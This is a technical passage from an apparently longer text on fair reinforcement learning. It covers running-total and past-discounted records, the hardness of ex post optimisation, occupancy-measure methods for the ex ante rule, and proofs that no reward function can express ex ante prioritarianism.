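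With some priority functions, the agent needs only part of the record. If f(v) = −e^(−v), raising everyone's total by the same amount shrinks the value of every gift by the same factor, so the agent only needs to know the gaps between people's totals. With the square root, the agent needs the totals themselves. Suppose it can give 4 to Ann or 5 to Bob, and Bob is 4 ahead. If Ann has 0 and Bob has 4, the gift to Ann adds 2 and the gift to Bob adds 1, so the agent should give to Ann. If they have 100 and 104, the gift to Ann adds 0.20 and the gift to Bob adds 0.24, so the agent should give to Bob.

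### The size of the problem

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) models a shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers. If no doughnut goes to waste, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of final totals, far fewer than the 5¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of gifts. With two customers there would be 101 combinations, and with ten about 4.3 trillion. The ordinary state still has to be combined with each possible set of totals, and Kim and colleagues note that if gifts can be of any size, the augmented state space is generally continuous even when the original one is small.

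The extra states also make it harder to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, because the agent needs examples of each situation at many different totals. Kim and colleagues' method assumes that the data cover every combination of state, totals and action that a policy could reach. They acknowledge that this is a much stronger requirement than covering the original states and actions.

Finding the best ex post policy exactly is NP-hard even without randomness, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Suppose the agent hands out items one at a time, and Ann and Bob would benefit equally from any given item. If the items are worth W in total, then for any strictly concave f the score cannot exceed 2·f(W/2), and the agent reaches that maximum only by dividing the value equally. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition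 problem, which is NP-complete. A method that always found the best ex post policy would therefore also solve partition.

For example, suppose items worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 arrive in that order. An agent that always gives the next item to whoever has less will leave the two people with 9 and 7. The best division gives 5 and 3 to one person and 4, 2 and 2 to the other, so that each has 8. To reach it, the agent must give the third item to the person who already has 5, although the other has only 4. An ex ante agent can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide who gets the whole collection. Each person's expected total is then 8, so the ex ante score is the same as for the best division.

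The practical loss may be small. The sum of the square roots is 5.646 for totals of 9 and 7, and 5.657 for totals of 8 and 8. When two people value the items equally, always helping whoever has less never leaves their totals further apart than the value of the largest item, so the loss is slight if the items are small compared with the totals.

Fan and colleagues prove a stronger result for the geometric mean. They turn the problem of dividing indivisible items into a decision process in which each item is a state and each action gives the item to one person. Earlier work had shown that approximating the best Nash welfare in the division problem to within some constant factor is NP-hard, so approximating the Nash welfare of the best policy is also NP-hard, even in a deterministic environment. By contrast, Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for maximising the Nash welfare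 of people's expected rewards.

The theorem covers problems in which the number of people can grow and people can value the same item differently, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for two or three people. It also doesn't apply directly to the sum of square roots. In a deterministic environment, maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, which is a prioritarian sum, so exact optimisation is hard for that sum too. But a constant factor in the geometric mean corresponds to a constant difference in the average logarithm, so the theorem doesn't give the same approximation factor for the sum of logarithms.

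Peng and colleagues give a method for the easier cases. They round the running totals down to a grid, which limits the number of augmented states, and then apply backward induction. For a smooth welfare function and a fixed number of people, the method gets as close to the best policy as the designer wants in pseudopolynomial time, meaning that the running time depends on the size of the numbers and not just on how many digits they have. In the partition example, if the items are worth 16 in total and all values are whole numbers, Ann's total can take only 17 values, so a small table is enough to find the best division. The table becomes unmanageable when the values are very large, and it gains another dimension with each extra person.

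Rounding the recorded amounts to an evenly spaced grid causes the largest scoring errors for the people who have least. The square root is steepest near zero, so rounding 0.01 down to 0 lowers a person's score by 0.1, while rounding 100.01 down to 100 lowers it by only 0.0005. If the agent rounds down after every step, a gift smaller than the grid spacing may never enter the record, however often the person receives it.

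### Observing rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose state includes running totals of past rewards must keep observing rewards after it has finished learning, so that it can update the totals. An ordinary agent can follow its learned policy without seeing any more rewards. They add that research on augmented states had focused on performance during learning and overlooked this requirement.

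The requirement is easy to meet in a video game, a simulator or online trading, where the designer can calculate the same rewards after deployment. It is harder to meet for robots. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to work out the rewards. A robot that depends on running totals of its rewards still needs this equipment after it has learned the task, unlike an ordinary robot. If the reward sensors failed, it couldn't follow its policy properly, even with its other sensors working. The problem is harder still for an agent that distributes benefits among people, because it has to find out how much each person benefited, and knowing what it gave them may not be enough.

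Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. This is easier than most reward modelling because the designer can observe the true rewards during training instead of inferring them from human preferences. But a prediction can't replace an observation when the reward depends on chance. In the two-gift example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first gift, which is the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The agent would never have encountered the resulting totals during training, and they don't show who missed out.

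The missing information can also change which option the agent should choose at the start. Vamplew and Foale add a safe option that gives 3 to each person, which scores 3.464 with the square root. The gamble scores 4 if the agent will see who gets the first gift but only 3.414 if it won't, so the agent should take the safe option when it won't have that information.

Vamplew and Foale conclude that if the rewards will be unavailable after deployment, the designer should already use the reward model when training the agent. This works when the welfare function is the minimum, but with the square root it works only if the designer uses the model for the record and not for the score. If the predicted (2, 2) also goes into the score, adding a second gift of 4 gives (6, 2), which scores 3.864. The agent would then choose the gamble because it scores higher than the safe option, although it is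 slightly worse. The error comes from applying f to an average of possible totals, as the ex ante rule does. During training, the designer should therefore show the agent the predicted totals but score each run by what people actually received. They also mention existing methods for agents that have extra information only during training, which suit this problem well.

### Fairness before the end of the run

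So far, only the final totals have counted. Alamdari and colleagues argue that people often want to judge fairness during the process as well. In their example, a programme has four months to deliver 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. It can send two monthly shipments of 20,000 to country A and then two to country B, or it can send 10,000 to each country every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the second seems fairer, especially if early doses prevent more illness.

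"Remembering to Be Fair" defines fairness as a function of the whole history. One function measures how well each person or group is doing at a given time, and another combines these levels into a score. Long-term fairness uses only the levels at the end, periodic fairness uses them at regular intervals, and anytime fairness uses them at every step. Bounded fairness uses them whenever some condition holds, such as after each dozen doughnuts are handed out. The international vaccine programme COVAX aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took account of how many doses it had already supplied to each country.

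With the square root, and doses counted in units of 10,000, the vaccine plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum over months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.41 | 4.00 | 10.83 |
| Equal shipments | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 12.29 |

The ex post rule, applied to the final number of doses, ranks the plans equally. A prioritarian could still prefer equal shipments on the grounds that early doses do more good. If they do, the rewards should reflect this. Country B then finishes with a lower total under the first plan, and the ordinary ex post rule can favour the second. If the doses do just as much good whenever they arrive, a prioritarian who prefers equal shipments must be appealing to Parfit's other kind of priority, for people who are worse off at the time.

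Alamdari and colleagues usually train their agents by rewarding the level of welfare at every step, whereas the construction by Kim and colleagues rewards the change in welfare. The two methods can lead to very different policies. When the level is rewarded, a benefit in month 1 counts in all four months and a benefit in month 4 counts once. For a single recipient, 1 unit in month 1 scores 4, while 4 units in month 4 score 2. A designer who wants the ex post rule should therefore reward changes.

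Alamdari and colleagues also prove which kinds of record a finite memory can hold. The function that measures how well people are doing must have finitely many possible values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute its current value from the history. A finite memory can track whose turn it is, for example, or whether each child has had at least one doughnut. It can't hold running totals if the process can go on forever, because they can grow without limit. Even checking whether two children have had the same number of doughnuts requires unlimited memory, since one child may be any number ahead. A rule that stopped counting at ten doughnuts each would need only a finite record, but a priority function always gives some value to the next benefit. In practice, they note, runs may be short enough for the agent to store the totals.

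The learning method FairQCM reduces the experience an agent needs to learn in the larger state space that the record creates. What a customer does next depends on the environment, not on the agent's record, so the agent can use one real experience to learn about many possible records. After giving a doughnut to someone who had two, it can calculate what the reward would have been if that person had had none or ten, and learn from those cases too. When the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions on learning hold, FairQCM provably converges to the best policy for its objective.

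### Letting the record fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a record that gives less weight to older benefits. At each step, the agent multiplies a person's previous total by a factor γₚ between 0 and 1 and adds the new benefit:

Zₜ = γₚ · Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

With γₚ = 1, the discounted total is the ordinary running total, and with γₚ = 0, only the current step counts. If γₚ is below 1 and no single benefit exceeds u_max, a person's discounted total cannot exceed u_max/(1 − γₚ), however long the run lasts. For benefits of at most 1, the limit is 10 when γₚ is 0.9 and 100 when γₚ is 0.99, whereas the ordinary total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh also tested agents on runs of up to 10,000 steps, and those using ordinary totals did badly on the longest runs.

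A running average stays within fixed limits, but to update it the agent has to know how many steps it covers, and that number keeps growing. Discounting solves this problem, but the state space can still be very large. With ten people, a limit of 100 each and a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10²⁰ combinations.

The factor γₚ also determines how quickly a past benefit loses weight. The weight halves in about 7 steps when γₚ is 0.9 and in about 69 when it is 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh cite research in psychology and behavioural economics suggesting that people give less weight to distant events and are more forgiving of old wrongs. In their example, Alice receives everything for ten steps because she is the only participant, and then Bob joins. An agent that keeps full totals may favour Bob until he catches up, which could seem unfair to Alice. Discounting shortens this period. But whether Bob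 deserves priority depends on how well off he was before he joined, and neither full nor discounted totals include this unless the designer enters it at the start.

Discounting can reverse who counts as worse off. Suppose that Ann received a benefit of 9 ten steps ago, Bob has just received a benefit of 4, and γₚ is 0.9. Ann's discounted total is 3.1 and Bob's is 4, so the agent gives priority to Ann, although she has received more than twice as much. This makes sense if the benefits are meals and Ann is hungry again, since the discounted total measures how she is doing now. It makes little sense if the benefits last, or if priority should go to people whose lives have gone worse as a whole. Evidence that people forgive old inequalities may help explain why they would accept such a rule, but it doesn't show that the person who has received more should get priority.

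Rewarding changes in welfare creates a further difficulty. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, most of the reward comes from the change in the welfare of the discounted totals. If these changes are not themselves discounted, they cancel as before and leave only the welfare of the final totals. With γₚ = 0.9, a benefit that arrives 100 steps before the end has a final weight of less than 0.00003. Over a run of 1,000 steps, an agent could neglect Bob for the first 900 with almost no loss of score, provided it treated him well in the last 100.

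## How is priority by expected outcomes maximised, and why can no reward function express it?

An agent that follows the ex ante rule needs no record of what people have received, provided it can randomise and knows how much of the run is left. But it has to choose its whole policy at once, because the value of helping Ann now depends on what the agent would have done if chance had gone another way. The usual learning methods ignore this dependence.

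### How often a policy takes each action

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't average their expected results. Suppose the agent reaches Ann by turning left at two junctions in a row, reaches Bob by turning right at both, and reaches no one by any other route. Whoever it reaches gets 1. One policy always turns left, and another always turns right. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that tosses a fair coin at every junction. That policy reaches Ann in a quarter of runs and Bob in another quarter, so each expects 0.25, whereas the average of the two original policies' expected results is 0.5 each.

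For this reason Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, average the policies' occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a run of fixed length, it is

q_h(s, a) = the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a.

In an endless run with discounting, the measure adds up these probabilities over all steps and gives later steps less weight. Person i's expected return is then

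J_i = Σ q_h(s, a) · r_i(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. Each term is a reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it, so the expected return is linear in q. Averaging two occupancy measures averages everyone's expected returns.

The ex ante rule therefore chooses q to maximise Σᵢ f(J_i), which is a concave function of q. The agent can't choose any q it likes, because the frequencies have to fit the environment. They can't be negative, the first step has to match the starting probabilities, and the agent must enter each state as often as it acts there:

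Σₐ q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

These conditions are all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. For discounted runs, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this polytope as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, so every possible measure is a weighted average of those. Any local maximum of a concave function on such a set is also its global maximum, so a method that keeps finding improvements cannot get stuck at a lower value.

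To turn an occupancy measure back into a policy, the agent divides the frequency of each action by the frequency of the state:

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b).

In the junction example, under the averaged measure, the agent turns left at the first junction in half of runs, and always turns left again if it reaches the next junction on the left. The resulting policy is to toss a coin once and then keep turning the same way, which scores 1.414 with the square root. Tossing at every junction scores 1.

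The same division shows why memory is unnecessary. Any policy that uses the past takes each action in some fraction of the runs that are in state s at step h, and a memoryless policy can use these fractions as its probabilities. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. If they are in each state equally often at one step, they take each action in each state equally often, so they are also in each state equally often at the next step. Their occupancy measures therefore match at every step, and so do everyone's expected returns.

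In a run of fixed length, the action probabilities may have to change over time, so the state has to include a clock. They don't have to change in an endless discounted run, where *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a one-to-one correspondence between discounted occupancy measures and policies that ignore the time, for the states that the agent can reach.

### When the best policy has to randomise

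An ordinary reward is linear on the polytope, so some corner always maximises it, and the corners are deterministic policies. A concave function can reach its maximum between corners. Kim and colleagues describe a choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) that illustrates the difference when f is the logarithm.

| Policy | Expected returns | Ex ante score (SER) | Ex post score (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
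| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Always (1, 9) | (1, 9) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Fair toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | 3.22 | 2.20 |

The toss is better than every deterministic policy and is the best policy under SER, while the middle action is best under ESR. No fixed weighting of the two people's rewards selects the middle action, because with equal weights it is worth 8 and the other two actions are worth 10 each, and unequal weights raise one of those two further. If the square root replaces the logarithm, the toss is still better ex ante, by 4.47 to 4, but all four policies tie ex post at 4.

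A deterministic policy may do as well as a stochastic one if there is time for people to take turns. If the agent faces the same three actions twice, it can choose (9, 1) and then (1, 9), and both people end up with 10. Randomisation matters when the run is too short, or the benefits too hard to divide, for the agent to share them out. The best expected returns lie on an outer face of the set of possible returns. With n people, such a face has at most n − 1 dimensions, so a mixture of n deterministic policies is always enough.

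### Solving a series of ordinary problems

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows how to solve problems of this kind with any algorithm that solves the ordinary problem. A simple version for the ex ante rule works as follows.

1. Start with a policy that gives everyone some expected return, and calculate J_i for each person.
2. Give each person the weight w_i = f′(J_i), the slope of the priority function at their expected return.
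3. Find the best policy for the single reward Σᵢ w_i r_i, as in an ordinary problem.
4. Mix this policy into the current one with a modest probability, recalculate the expected returns, and go back to step 2.

The slope measures how much a small improvement in someone's expected return adds to the score, so people with lower expected returns get larger weights. The agent can stop when the policy from step 3 has no higher weighted return than the current one. Because f is concave, moving from J to any other expected returns J′ raises the score by at most Σᵢ w_i(J′_i − J_i), so if no policy makes that sum positive, no policy has a higher score than the current one.

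The next table applies this to the earlier case in which Ann would gain 1 and Bob 0.5. The best lottery under the square root gives Ann a two-thirds chance. The calculation starts from a fair coin and mixes in each new policy so that all policies so far have equal shares.

| Round | Ann's chance | Weighted gain from helping Ann | Weighted gain from helping Bob | Policy to mix in | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
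| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 | Help Ann | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.577 | 0.707 | Help Bob | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 | Help Ann | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.577 | Help Ann | 1/5 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.598 | 0.645 | Help Bob | 1/6 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.548 | Help Ann | 1/7 |

Ann's chance overshoots in both directions, by less each time, and reaches 0.65 in round 10. From round 4 onwards, the score is within half a per cent of the maximum of 1.225. In the general method of Zahavy and colleagues, the error after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K if the designer chooses suitable algorithms for setting the weights and solving the ordinary problems.

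The square root's slope is infinite at zero, so an agent that begins by always helping Ann would give Bob an infinite weight. Guarantees for these methods usually assume bounded slopes, which a designer can ensure by using √(v + 0.01), for example, instead of √v.

Solving a complete problem in every round takes a lot of computation. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests following the gradient of the welfare function instead, by adjusting the policy's parameters a little at a time. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) does this for a broad class of concave objectives, in environments that the agent has to explore and that may have too many states to list. Its algorithm uses the slopes of the objective as "pseudo-rewards", which change whenever the policy does, and at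 the end chooses at random among the policies from all rounds. Because the objective is concave, this mixture scores at least as well as those policies do on average. In the more efficient version of the algorithm, the number of runs needed to come within ε of the best score grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from an error that depends on which policies the agent can represent.

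That guarantee doesn't directly cover the ex ante rule. Lin and colleagues assume that the objective is a sum of separate functions for each step, and that each slope depends on only a few of the frequencies in the occupancy measure. The ex ante rule applies f to a person's total over the whole run, so the slope depends on everything that affects the total. The rule is easier to handle than their general problem in one way, because the agent needs only one estimated expected return per person to set the weights.

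### Keeping the weights

When Ann's chance is two-thirds, her weight is 0.612 and Bob's is 1.225. Helping Ann and helping Bob are both worth 0.612, so every policy is optimal for these weights, including always helping Ann. An ordinary algorithm given only the final weights might return that policy, so the agent has to store the planned probabilities as well as the weights.

An agent that keeps its original weights carries out its plan. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to spend its hour on Ann or Bob. Each has an expected benefit of 0.5, and so a weight of 0.707. If the coin selects Ann, helping her is still worth 0.707 on these weights, while dividing the hour so that each gets 0.4 is worth 0.566, so the agent helps Ann. If it recalculates the weights after the toss, Ann's expected benefit is 1 and Bob's is 0, which makes Bob's weight unbounded, and the agent abandons the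 plan.

In Gustafsson's case, where the agent can leave Alice and Bob at 1 each or switch to 1.6 for one and 0.5 for the other, the best plan always switches. It gives both people equal expectations and therefore equal weights, so switching (a total of 2.1) beats staying (a total of 2) whichever way the coin lands. An agent that recalculates after the coin lands, and may randomise, switches only a third of the time. This gives the two people expectations of 1.2 and 0.83 at that point, for a score of 2.008, slightly above the 2 for staying. From the start, however, each person would expect only about 1.017.

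An agent can therefore implement resolute choice by keeping its weights fixed, whether or not resolute choice is morally right. Fixed weights also make the later part of the plan an ordinary decision problem. The agent can work out which actions are still worth considering without thinking about the other branches, because the weights already reflect them.

### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation. It defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, given the available action that makes this sum largest. An agent can solve the equation one state at a time because the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other states.

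This condition fails under the ex ante rule. As Kim and colleagues explain, an action's contribution depends on the policy's overall expected return vector. The value of helping Ann if the coin lands heads is therefore undefined until the agent has settled what it would do on tails, and vice versa.

A natural repair is to store, for each state and action, a vector of each person's expected return from that point on, and to choose the action whose vector has the highest welfare. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) show that this kind of method can miss the best SER policy when transitions are random. It can also converge to a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that another policy is at least as good on every component and better on some. In Gustafsson's case, for example, a deterministic agent that compares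 these vectors after the coin lands always stays, which gives both people lower expectations than always switching.

Adding running totals to the state, as the ex post rule requires, doesn't solve the problem. When the coin lands heads, nobody has received anything yet, so the totals are the same whatever the agent would have done on tails.

The same difficulty arises in finance. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, study decisions such as how much a pensioner should withdraw each year, with objectives that may include the variance of final wealth. They train a policy for all decision times together by solving one problem at the start. They note that if the objective has no recursive form like Bellman's, the result is a "pre-commitment" strategy, which is best when judged at the start but may not be when judged later.

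### Agents that cannot randomise

An agent that can follow only deterministic policies may still need a memory. In the earlier example, chance gives 4 to Ann or Bob, and then the agent gives 4 to one of them. Choosing by a fair coin toss scores 4 ex ante, the same as choosing with a record of the first gift. An agent that can't toss a coin scores only 3.864 without the record. With the record, it can reach 4 by using the environment's randomness instead of its own.

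It isn't obvious what such a record should contain when rewards are random. Vamplew and Foale describe an argument they made with Dazeley in 2022 about how to maximise SER. They proposed that the agent should add up the expected reward of each transition it has made, not the reward it received.

The ex ante rule doesn't compensate people for bad luck. Suppose Ann first receives 8 or nothing, with equal probability, while Bob receives 4 for certain. The agent can then give 2 to Ann or 4 to Bob. If the agent records expected totals, it starts from (4, 4) and gives to Bob, for an ex ante score of √4 + √8 ≈ 4.828. If it records actual totals and maximises the sum of their square roots, it gives to Ann whenever she received nothing and to Bob otherwise. The expected returns are then (5, 6), and the ex ante score falls to 4.685. Under the ex post rule, helping Ann after her bad luck would be right.

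A record of expected totals can also omit useful information. If the agent passes through the same states whoever receives the first of the two gifts, its record is always (2, 2), and if it cannot randomise, it again achieves only 3.864. So neither kind of record is best in every case, and an agent that can randomise needs neither.

### Why no reward function is enough

Suppose that some reward function ranks policies exactly as the ex ante rule does. It can be as complicated as we like and may depend on everything that has happened in the run. Let V_A be the expected total reward of helping Ann and V_B that of helping Bob. A third policy tosses a fair coin and then follows one of the first two. Half of its runs are runs of the first policy and half are runs of the second, so its expected total reward is

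½V_A + ½V_B.

Under any reward function, the value of the toss is an average of the values of the two sure options, so it cannot be higher than both. The ex ante rule assigns 1.414 to the toss and 1 to each sure option, so no reward function can express it.

The proof works for any priority function. Whenever two policies have equal ex ante scores but different expected returns, an even mixture of them scores higher than either, because the function is strictly concave. A designer could make the toss optimal by giving the same reward for helping either person, but then always helping Ann would be optimal too.

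Giving the agent a bonus for tossing does not reproduce the ex ante rule, even if the agent sets the odds on a separate device, so that the history of the run can include the odds and the reward can depend on them. An agent that sets the device to favour Ann for certain in half of runs, and Bob for certain in the other half, gives both people the same expectations as a fair toss but earns no bonus. To reproduce the rule, the reward would have to depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in runs that never happen. Lin and colleagues use pseudo-rewards that do depend on the policy, and they accordingly describe their objectives as ones that no fixed rewards can express.

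*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, by Zahavy and colleagues, proves that a stationary reward, which depends only on the state and action, is not enough in general. Every stationary reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some concave objectives have none. The argument from averages extends the result to rewards that depend on the whole history. The paper's title does not contradict this, because it refers to rewards that change from round to round.

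The ex post rule avoids this obstacle because it averages over runs. The score it gives to a coin toss between two policies is the average of their scores, as with any reward function. A reward that depends on the history can therefore express the rule, and so can an ordinary reward if the state includes the running totals.

### What rewards can express

This difference fits a general result about the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories and identify the conditions under which the claim is true. Four of these conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Any goal that satisfies them has a reward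 function, if the reward may depend on the whole history. The ex ante rule fails independence, so even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express it.

For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Placing the same step before two histories may only multiply the difference in their values by a fixed factor, the discount for that step. The ex post rule satisfies the first four axioms but not this one. If nobody has anything, giving 4 to Ann is as good as giving 4 to Bob, so the difference is zero. If both histories instead begin with a gift of 4 to Ann, giving the next 4 to Bob is better by 1.17, which is not a multiple of zero.

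Other goals violate independence too. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one expected reward while keeping a second above a minimum. Their agent prefers prospect A to prospect B because only A meets the minimum. Mixing each with the same third prospect brings both above the minimum, and the agent then prefers the mixture containing B because B earns more of the first reward. Guaranteeing each person a minimum expected return can therefore violate independence, as the ex ante rule does.

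Skalse and Abate reach the result about the ex ante rule in a different way. They consider rules that rank policies by several expected returns, and prove that a Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. They call this an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, but it doesn't follow simply from that theorem, because a run can have infinitely many possible histories and the agent can produce only some of the probability distributions over them.

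To explain the result, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that maximises the lower of two expected returns and can earn one unit of either at each step. They say that its best choice may depend on what it has already earned. But the agent doesn't need a record of its earnings, because tossing a fair coin at every step gives the two returns the highest possible equal expectations. A Markovian reward can't make the agent prefer tossing the coin to always earning the same kind of reward.

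Skalse and Abate's second theorem matters for the ex post rule even when only one person is affected, because a Markovian reward can depend on the past only through the current state. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards can rank all conceivable histories in the same order only if one return is a linear function of the other. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each state in only one way, so the state determines everything that has happened, including the totals. This exception doesn't help the ex ante rule, since a single choice between Ann and Bob is already a tree.

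Reward functions cannot express some goals even when the agent never randomises. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. If one action helps Ann and the other helps Bob, the task is to help each of them once. Because the rewards from the two states add up, the values of the two fair policies have the same sum as the values of the two unfair ones, which always help Ann or always help Bob. If both fair policies are optimal, the unfair ones must be optimal too.

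A designer can avoid this problem by rewarding just one of the fair policies, such as helping Ann first and Bob second. More generally, Skalse and Abate observe that a Markovian reward can make any chosen policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and memoryless. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment seldom finds the best one. Under the ex ante rule, a reward can fail even the weaker requirement of identifying the optimal policies. When every optimal policy randomises, any reward that makes those policies optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal.

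This matters for agents that infer rewards from people's choices. Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods fit a single Markovian reward, and these methods will misdescribe anyone whose preferences don't have that form. Suppose an agent watches a mother who always tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Her behaviour is optimal only under rewards that assign the same value to either child getting it. An agent that learned those rewards would itself have no reason to toss a coin.

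## Does the difference disappear when a policy is run many times?

The two rules disagree because people's actual results vary around their expected results. If the same people face the same gamble repeatedly, their average results approach their expected results, so the disagreement might seem to matter only when a policy runs once. The usual advice in multi-objective reinforcement learning rests on this idea. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), SER is correct when a policy will run many times and the average return determines the agent's utility, and ESR is correct when the return of a single run is what matters.

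*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a commuter. If her employer is flexible, she can plan with SER, because early arrivals compensate for late ones. If her employer fines her for every late arrival, each journey counts separately, so she should use ESR.

The commuter who loses on one day is the same person who gains on another, but this isn't guaranteed when the components of the return vector represent different people.

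### The same two people, many tosses

Suppose Ann and Bob toss a fair coin n times, and the winner of each toss gets one unit. Let each person's well-being be their average per toss, so that extra tosses don't in themselves make anyone better off. Each expects one half however many tosses there are, so with the square root the ex ante score is always 1.414. If Ann wins X of the tosses, the ex post score is

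E[√(X/n) + √(1 − X/n)].

With two tosses, there is a 50% chance that each person wins once, which scores 1.414, and a 50% chance that one person wins both, which scores 1, so the average score is 1.207. The table also shows the ex post scores if Ann and Bob take turns instead, and the average score per pair if each toss is for a new pair of people.

| Number of tosses or turns | Same pair, tossing | Same pair, taking turns | New pair for each toss |
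|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.207 | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.295 | 1.394 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.338 | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.394 | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.412 | 1.414 | 1.000 |

For the same pair, the gap between the rules is about 0.18/n when n is large. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. If the objective is curved enough everywhere, the gap between judging a policy on K independent runs and judging it on infinitely many can't shrink faster than 1/K.

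Even a few repetitions can change the agent's choice. If it divides the hour every time, Ann and Bob get 0.4 each and the score is 1.265. Under the ex post rule, dividing scores higher than tossing when there are one or two repetitions, but tossing scores higher when there are three or more.

How many runs are enough depends on the problem. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that plans for infinitely many runs although people will judge it on only n. Their upper limit on the resulting loss falls as 1/√n, so cutting the limit to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. They warn that the loss can be serious when n is 1, as when an investor uses a trading strategy once or an engineer trains a robot in a simulator and then assesses it on a single real run. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving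 General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, offer the first method for single runs of endless discounted problems, a search that plans ahead while the agent is acting.

### When repetition doesn't help

These calculations pool each person's results from all the runs before applying the curved function. That makes sense for Ann and Bob, who take part in every toss. But if each of 100 tosses involves a new pair, 100 people get one unit and 100 people get nothing, however the coins land. The ex post scores add up to 100 and the ex ante scores to 141.4. The gap stays at 0.414 per pair, so the total gap grows with every toss.

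The components of a return vector often stand for roles, such as the first and second patient in a queue, so a designer could easily overlook that the average return for each role may settle at one half even though no patient receives one half. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about treatment plans, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the overall average. Using a policy on thousands of patients is therefore no reason for a hospital to choose SER. It could still choose SER because it thinks each patient's chances matter, or because it accepts ex ante Pareto, but those reasons apply just as well to a policy that runs once.

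Even for the same people, repetition does little to reduce the difference if the draws are strongly correlated. If one toss decides who will win every later round, the ex post score stays at 1. If each round instead goes to the previous winner with probability 0.9, a hundred rounds even out the outcomes about as much as a dozen independent tosses would.

Santos and colleagues show that in an endless run, the gap disappears for objectives that depend on long-run averages if each policy always settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever chance takes it at first. The gap can persist if a run can become trapped in one of several sets, as when an agent goes to Ann's street or Bob's and can never leave. In their experiments, adding a small chance of moving to any other state closed the gap in long-run averages. But outcomes can take many rounds to even out. If the winner changes once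 in a thousand rounds on average, a thousand rounds even out less than two independent coin tosses would.

With discounting, the gap generally remains even in an endless run, because the early steps carry much of the weight. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted average of an endless series of tosses varies as much as the plain average of 19 tosses.

For the difference to disappear, gains at one time must also make up for losses at another. If Ann ate for a month while Bob starved, and then they swapped, their average meals per day would be a poor measure of their well-being. And if the loser of a toss dies, he can't be compensated by winning a later one.

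### How long should a run be?

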